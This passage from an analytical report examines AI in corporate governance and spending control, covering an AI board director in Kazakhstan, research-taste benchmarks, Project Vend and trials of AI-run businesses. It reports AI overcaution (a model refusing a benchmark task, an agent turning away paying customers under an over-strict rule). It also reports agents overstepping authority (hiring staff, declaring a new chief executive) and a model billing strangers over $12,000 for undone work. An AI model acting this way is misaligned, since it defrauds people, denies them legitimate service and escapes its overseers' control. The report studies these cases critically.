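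The fund now faces another overhaul after a corruption scandal (Smolina). Zhenis Kassymbek became its head on December 1, 2026 (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The president has ordered an assessment of the fund by the end of March 2027 and wants more emphasis on AI (Ак Жайык, *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*). There is no public evidence that SKAI warned the board about the problems behind the scandal or that it missed them. The assessment would be a good opportunity to publish SKAI's voting record.

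### Whether software can legally be a director

Kazakhstan's company law seems to rule out an AI director: "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors." When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a special law under which the government elects the fund's board. Unicase Law Firm replies that this law determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible, and that ordinary company law applies wherever the special law makes no exception.

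Unicase warns that courts could overturn board decisions because SKAI took part in them, although it does not challenge the appointment itself. Overturned decisions would affect investors who bought the fund's bonds or signed contracts with it. Absentee votes are a particular problem because somebody has to complete SKAI's ballot, and the law forbids directors from transferring their functions to anyone else.

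A shareholder can challenge an improper decision in court, and so can a director who voted against it or didn't take part. The fund's only shareholder elected SKAI, so a challenge would most likely come from a director. The fund could reduce the risk of a challenge by recording that each decision had a quorum and a majority without SKAI. That record would protect investors, but it would also confirm that SKAI's vote didn't affect the outcome.

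Another law complicates SKAI's position. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which dates from less than two months after SKAI's election, sorts AI systems by how independently they make decisions:

| Level of autonomy | Legal definition | What it would mean for SKAI's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The system recommends and a person always makes the final choice | A person casts the vote |
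| Medium | The system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision | A person can veto the vote |
| High | No person can correct or cancel the decision | SKAI casts the vote alone |

At the low and medium levels of autonomy, someone other than the eight listed members has power over a vote on the board. A highly autonomous SKAI would avoid this, but the law leaves the rules for such systems to other legislation. The fund's public documents do not state which level applies. The law also requires owners and users of AI systems to maintain continuous control over them. It is hard to see how the fund can do this and also treat SKAI as independent of the fund's management.

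### How far directors may rely on AI

American law mostly rules out AI directors too. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) notes that Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, and other states require every director to be a natural person. A more common legal question is how far human directors may rely on AI. Fagan cites Katja Langenbucher's *Ownership and Trust*, which argues that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. Langenbucher also suggests that courts examine some uses of AI by boards more strictly than others. By her standard, the other directors' ability to reject SKAI's advice matters more than whether SKAI has a vote.

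Fagan expects boards to oversee AI less as it improves, and thinks this erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time." His example is a company that sells automated tax advice. Its software scans the tax code and updates its own rules, and the board has to decide whether human specialists should check the updates. Fagan argues that once the software is more accurate than the specialists, the directors can fulfill their duties without those checks. They need only make sure that the software is still better than people, perhaps by confirming that it is up to date. The law already lets managers rely in good faith on honest subordinates, and Fagan would apply the same principle to algorithms.

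Fagan's argument for relaxing human checks is persuasive for tax rules, because specialists can compare the software's answers with the correct ones. At Samruk-Kazyna, the results of the board's decisions about pipelines and railways take years to appear. The fund also has to support domestic producers and pay for social projects, so directors can reasonably disagree about what counts as a good result. They could not easily establish that SKAI decides better than they do, and the argument doesn't apply unless they can.

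Fagan accepts part of this. He writes that some changes are impossible to foresee, so no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion, and that human oversight remains essential where people are at least competitive with machines. But he expects companies to move the parts of their business that can run by fixed rules into separate entities. A board could then stop supervising one routine activity after another, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear, although Fagan presents this mainly as a gain in efficiency.

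One answer to Fagan is that people will keep checking AI as long as they are liable for its mistakes. Kazakhstan's company law makes directors responsible for losses they cause but excuses those who voted against the decision. It also protects a director who acted properly on up-to-date information and reasonably believed that the decision would benefit the company. SKAI can't pay damages, so seven people bear the legal risk for a board with eight votes. Each of them has a reason to examine SKAI's advice and vote against a proposal if the advice seems wrong. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a member of parliament quoted in Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control*, said of AI in general that it is not a legal subject, so responsibility stays with the people who use it. Judge McMahon took a similar view when the US government tried to blame ChatGPT.

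However, liability motivates directors only if somebody is likely to sue them. A company in Kazakhstan can sue its directors if its shareholders decide it should. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI and whose prime minister chairs the board, so it has little reason to support a lawsuit against directors for relying on SKAI. Liability could even encourage deference, because a director who followed SKAI could cite its analysis as proof that she acted on good information. Courts could prevent this by asking what she did to check the analysis.

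### AI observers and shareholder votes

In 2024, International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a non-voting position of AI observer in its boardroom for Aiden Insight, a product of the Abu Dhabi company G42. According to Unicase, Aiden follows the board's discussions and offers analysis and recommendations in real time. Fergana News reports that a 2025 version can also analyze the company's entire portfolio.

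Aiden has no vote, so a person is responsible for every vote, and nobody has to sign a ballot for Aiden or decide whether it counts toward a quorum. It may still have more influence than SKAI, since directors hear its analysis while they are deciding. Public descriptions cover what Aiden can do but not whether it has changed a decision, so its real authority is as uncertain as SKAI's.

AI can also affect a company's board from outside, through its shareholders. JPMorgan uses AI in shareholder voting, where investors elect directors and vote on matters such as executives' pay. Large investors have far more votes to cast than the members of any one board. An investor voting on ten items at each of 3,000 annual meetings would cast 30,000 votes. At ten minutes per vote, this would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. An investor with a small team would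 probably follow the AI's recommendation on most items and study only the contested ones. The AI could then determine how the investor casts thousands of votes a year, even though it has no formal right to vote.

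## Tests of AI agents that choose experiments or control spending

Outsiders can't tell whether SKAI has ever changed an investment, because its votes are not public. Researchers can learn more by giving an AI agent a budget and recording what it does. In 2026 they tested agents that chose which research experiments to run with limited computing power, and agents that ran small businesses with real money.

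### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark tests the last two skills with eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as curating training data and modeling human preferences.

The AI under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results. It describes each experiment to a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs the experiment, and reports back. Every participant uses the same coder, so differences in the results should reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

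Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coder and budget as the AIs but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. That standard is fairly demanding because the researchers averaged six attempts by each AI.

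The main measure is efficiency:

efficiency = expert's computing time ÷ AI's computing time, for the same score.

If the AI and the expert finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. An AI that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours for the same work. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the result covers only seven tasks because the model refused one. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

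The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, but their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can rise faster than scores because progress slows toward the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of her final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. An AI that finishes at 90% of her score has an efficiency of 0.5, and one that matches her has an efficiency of 1, so an 11% higher score doubles the efficiency. The time saved matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but final scores are a better measure for one that wants the best possible result.

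### Choosing which questions to study

TasteVal gives agents a question and a quick, reliable way to score their answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by roughly half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of this drop, and no experts worked under the same conditions. But research funders are usually closer to this harder version, because they have no quick way to score a ten-year program.

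The models also took less account of luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A funder with the same habit would give more money to projects on the strength of one good result.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may have offered little reward for inventing something in the time available.

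In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments for each paper, and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, so Kanke could see what even the low-ranked proposals produced. This avoided the selective labels problem that venture funds face.

Three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty assessed the 415 proposals, and 194 passed as sound, valuable and new. The models were less good at choosing among their own proposals. Their first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that these choices were better than the experiment each model had written down first. The models also tended to make similar proposals. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models listed the same experiment first. A laboratory that consults several models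 for a wider range of ideas may therefore get less variety than it expects.

The auditors were AI models, and two of the three were also among the models tested. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, uses human judgments instead. It presents pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measures how often a model prefers the same one as experienced researchers. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

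Together, these tests make a good case for letting AI choose experiments once people have set a goal and a way to measure it, but a much weaker case for letting AI choose the goal.

### What AI companies reserve for people

Anthropic describes a similar division of labor in its own research. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, but people were still better at choosing problems, judging whether to believe a result, and knowing when to give up on an approach. Choosing a problem and giving up on an approach are funding decisions because they determine where researchers' time and computing power go.

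Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and used about $18,000 of computing power. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People decided to run the project, chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents in effect controlled how the project spent its computing budget.

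Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude's 51% of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time with the best model of April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's choices are improving, but the figures don't show that it chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

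OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Fortune (2026). It hopes to have a system that can set its own research questions by March 2028. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* reports that agents do 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every day a human researcher works. People at OpenAI still oversee research priorities, the evaluation of results, and decisions to scale up or pause systems.

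Some outside evidence supports these claims. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. In a June summary, METR (2026) noted that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment. But the assessment covered a single month early in the year, and the companies' models have improved considerably since.

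As AI gets better at choosing experiments, teams lose more time by leaving those choices to people. At the efficiency of Opus 5.5, a team whose human expert picks the experiments takes 40 hours to get a result that a rival's AI gets in 17. If efficiency doubles again, the rival will need less than nine hours, while the expert's team will still need 40. Companies also expect a lasting advantage from such gains. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that improvements in the use of computing power "build on each other" and that Claude will be able to find them by itself.

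This pressure applies most directly to experiments with a fixed goal, but it can also affect the decisions people still make themselves. If experiments finish sooner, people have to choose new directions more often. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day supervising 3.1 agent-workdays would have about two and a half hours for each. With ten times as many agents, she would have about 15 minutes. She would probably rely on the agents to summarize the results and suggest what to do next, so she could keep formal authority over research priorities while much of the real authority passed to the agents.

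### An AI shopkeeper with an AI chief executive

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs tested control of spending on a much smaller scale with Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran the shop alone. According to Anthropic, it could search the web for products, ask people to restock the shelves, and keep notes on its balances and expected cash flow. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

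Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had better tools for comparing suppliers. Anthropic also gave it a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 20% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $4 in revenue, while a refund costs the full $20. The drop in discounts therefore made Cash look more disciplined than it was, because the shop lost some of the same revenue through refunds and store credits instead.

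The shop became more successful, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thought this may have happened despite the chief executive. It gave more credit to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and management during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

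Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the shop, and a colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to restore Cash to the post.

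In each case, a person stepped in with information or authority that the agents lacked. Anthropic had also withheld access to payments, so Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Project Vend therefore tested an AI supervisor only alongside human control.

The project also shows how human scrutiny can fade without anyone deciding to reduce it. Anthropic noticed that employees were making fewer attempts to trick the shop's agent, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, and brought in Wall Street Journal reporters to try. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A company that saw only the falling number of incidents in its own office might have overestimated how safe the agent was.

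### Businesses run by newer models

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledged that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Models have since become much better at running a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Real businesses are more complicated. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that AI performs better the simpler the operation is, and that a café and a shop with human staff had been harder to run than vending machines, according to Fortune (2026).

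Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. One, Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

The latest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with results from December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses. Every business started with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

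| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but spent heavily on advertising, and about half of its loss came from one business that sold funeral programs. With only five businesses per model, the difference between first and second place could easily be due to chance.

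An agent that left all its money in the bank would have won. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of the ability to run a business, since most new firms spend money before they earn any. The trial had no human competitors, so it can't show whether people would have done better in the same time. The best current models did not reliably turn a small budget into a profit when left alone, though Andon Labs concluded that they are getting close.

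### Whether an AI supervisor can replace a human veto

The December trial does not show whether AI supervision works. The models could start other agents to help them, but Andon Labs did not compare businesses with an AI supervisor to businesses without one.

Kanke compared runs in which a single agent proposed research experiments with runs in which a team of copies of the same model drafted, criticized and selected them. The teams cost about 56% more per paper but did not produce measurably better proposals overall. This is consistent with Project Vend, where a supervisor built on the same model as the agent it supervised added little.

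A supervisor that shares an agent's blind spots can let through many more bad proposals. Suppose an agent makes 100 bad spending proposals, and its supervisor rejects 80% of those whose faults it can recognize. If the supervisor can recognize all the faults, 20 bad proposals get through. If it shares the agent's blind spots on half of the proposals, those 50 get through along with 10 of the others, for a total of 60. A supervisor built on a different model might do better, though the eight identical first choices in Kanke's study suggest that different models can share blind spots too.

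AI checks can still be useful. Anthropic estimated that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website, including some that its engineers had missed. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating in TasteVal, and people confirmed every case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions, but it was also based on that model. Confirming the flagged cases does not show whether the auditor missed others.

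Newer models may also be less lenient than Seymour Cash, which ran on models from 2025. Anthropic blamed many of the shop's problems on training that made the models eager to help. Faisal reports that in the December trial, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, and GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times. A supervisor built on one of these models might approve far fewer bad requests than Cash did, but it might also reject good ones, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it turned away customers. These results weaken the evidence that AI supervisors are too permissive, but they don't show that one can safely replace a person.

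A direct test of supervision would be fairly cheap. Andon Labs could randomly assign businesses to have no supervisor, an AI supervisor built on the same model, an AI supervisor built on a different model, or a human supervisor. If results varied as much as they did among GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses, about 60 businesses per group would be enough to detect a $50 difference in average profit. At an average loss of $89 per business, each group would lose a little over $5,000, not counting computing and the human supervisors' time. But even a test of this size could miss rare, expensive mistakes, such as an illegal contract, which are a main reason to keep a human veto.
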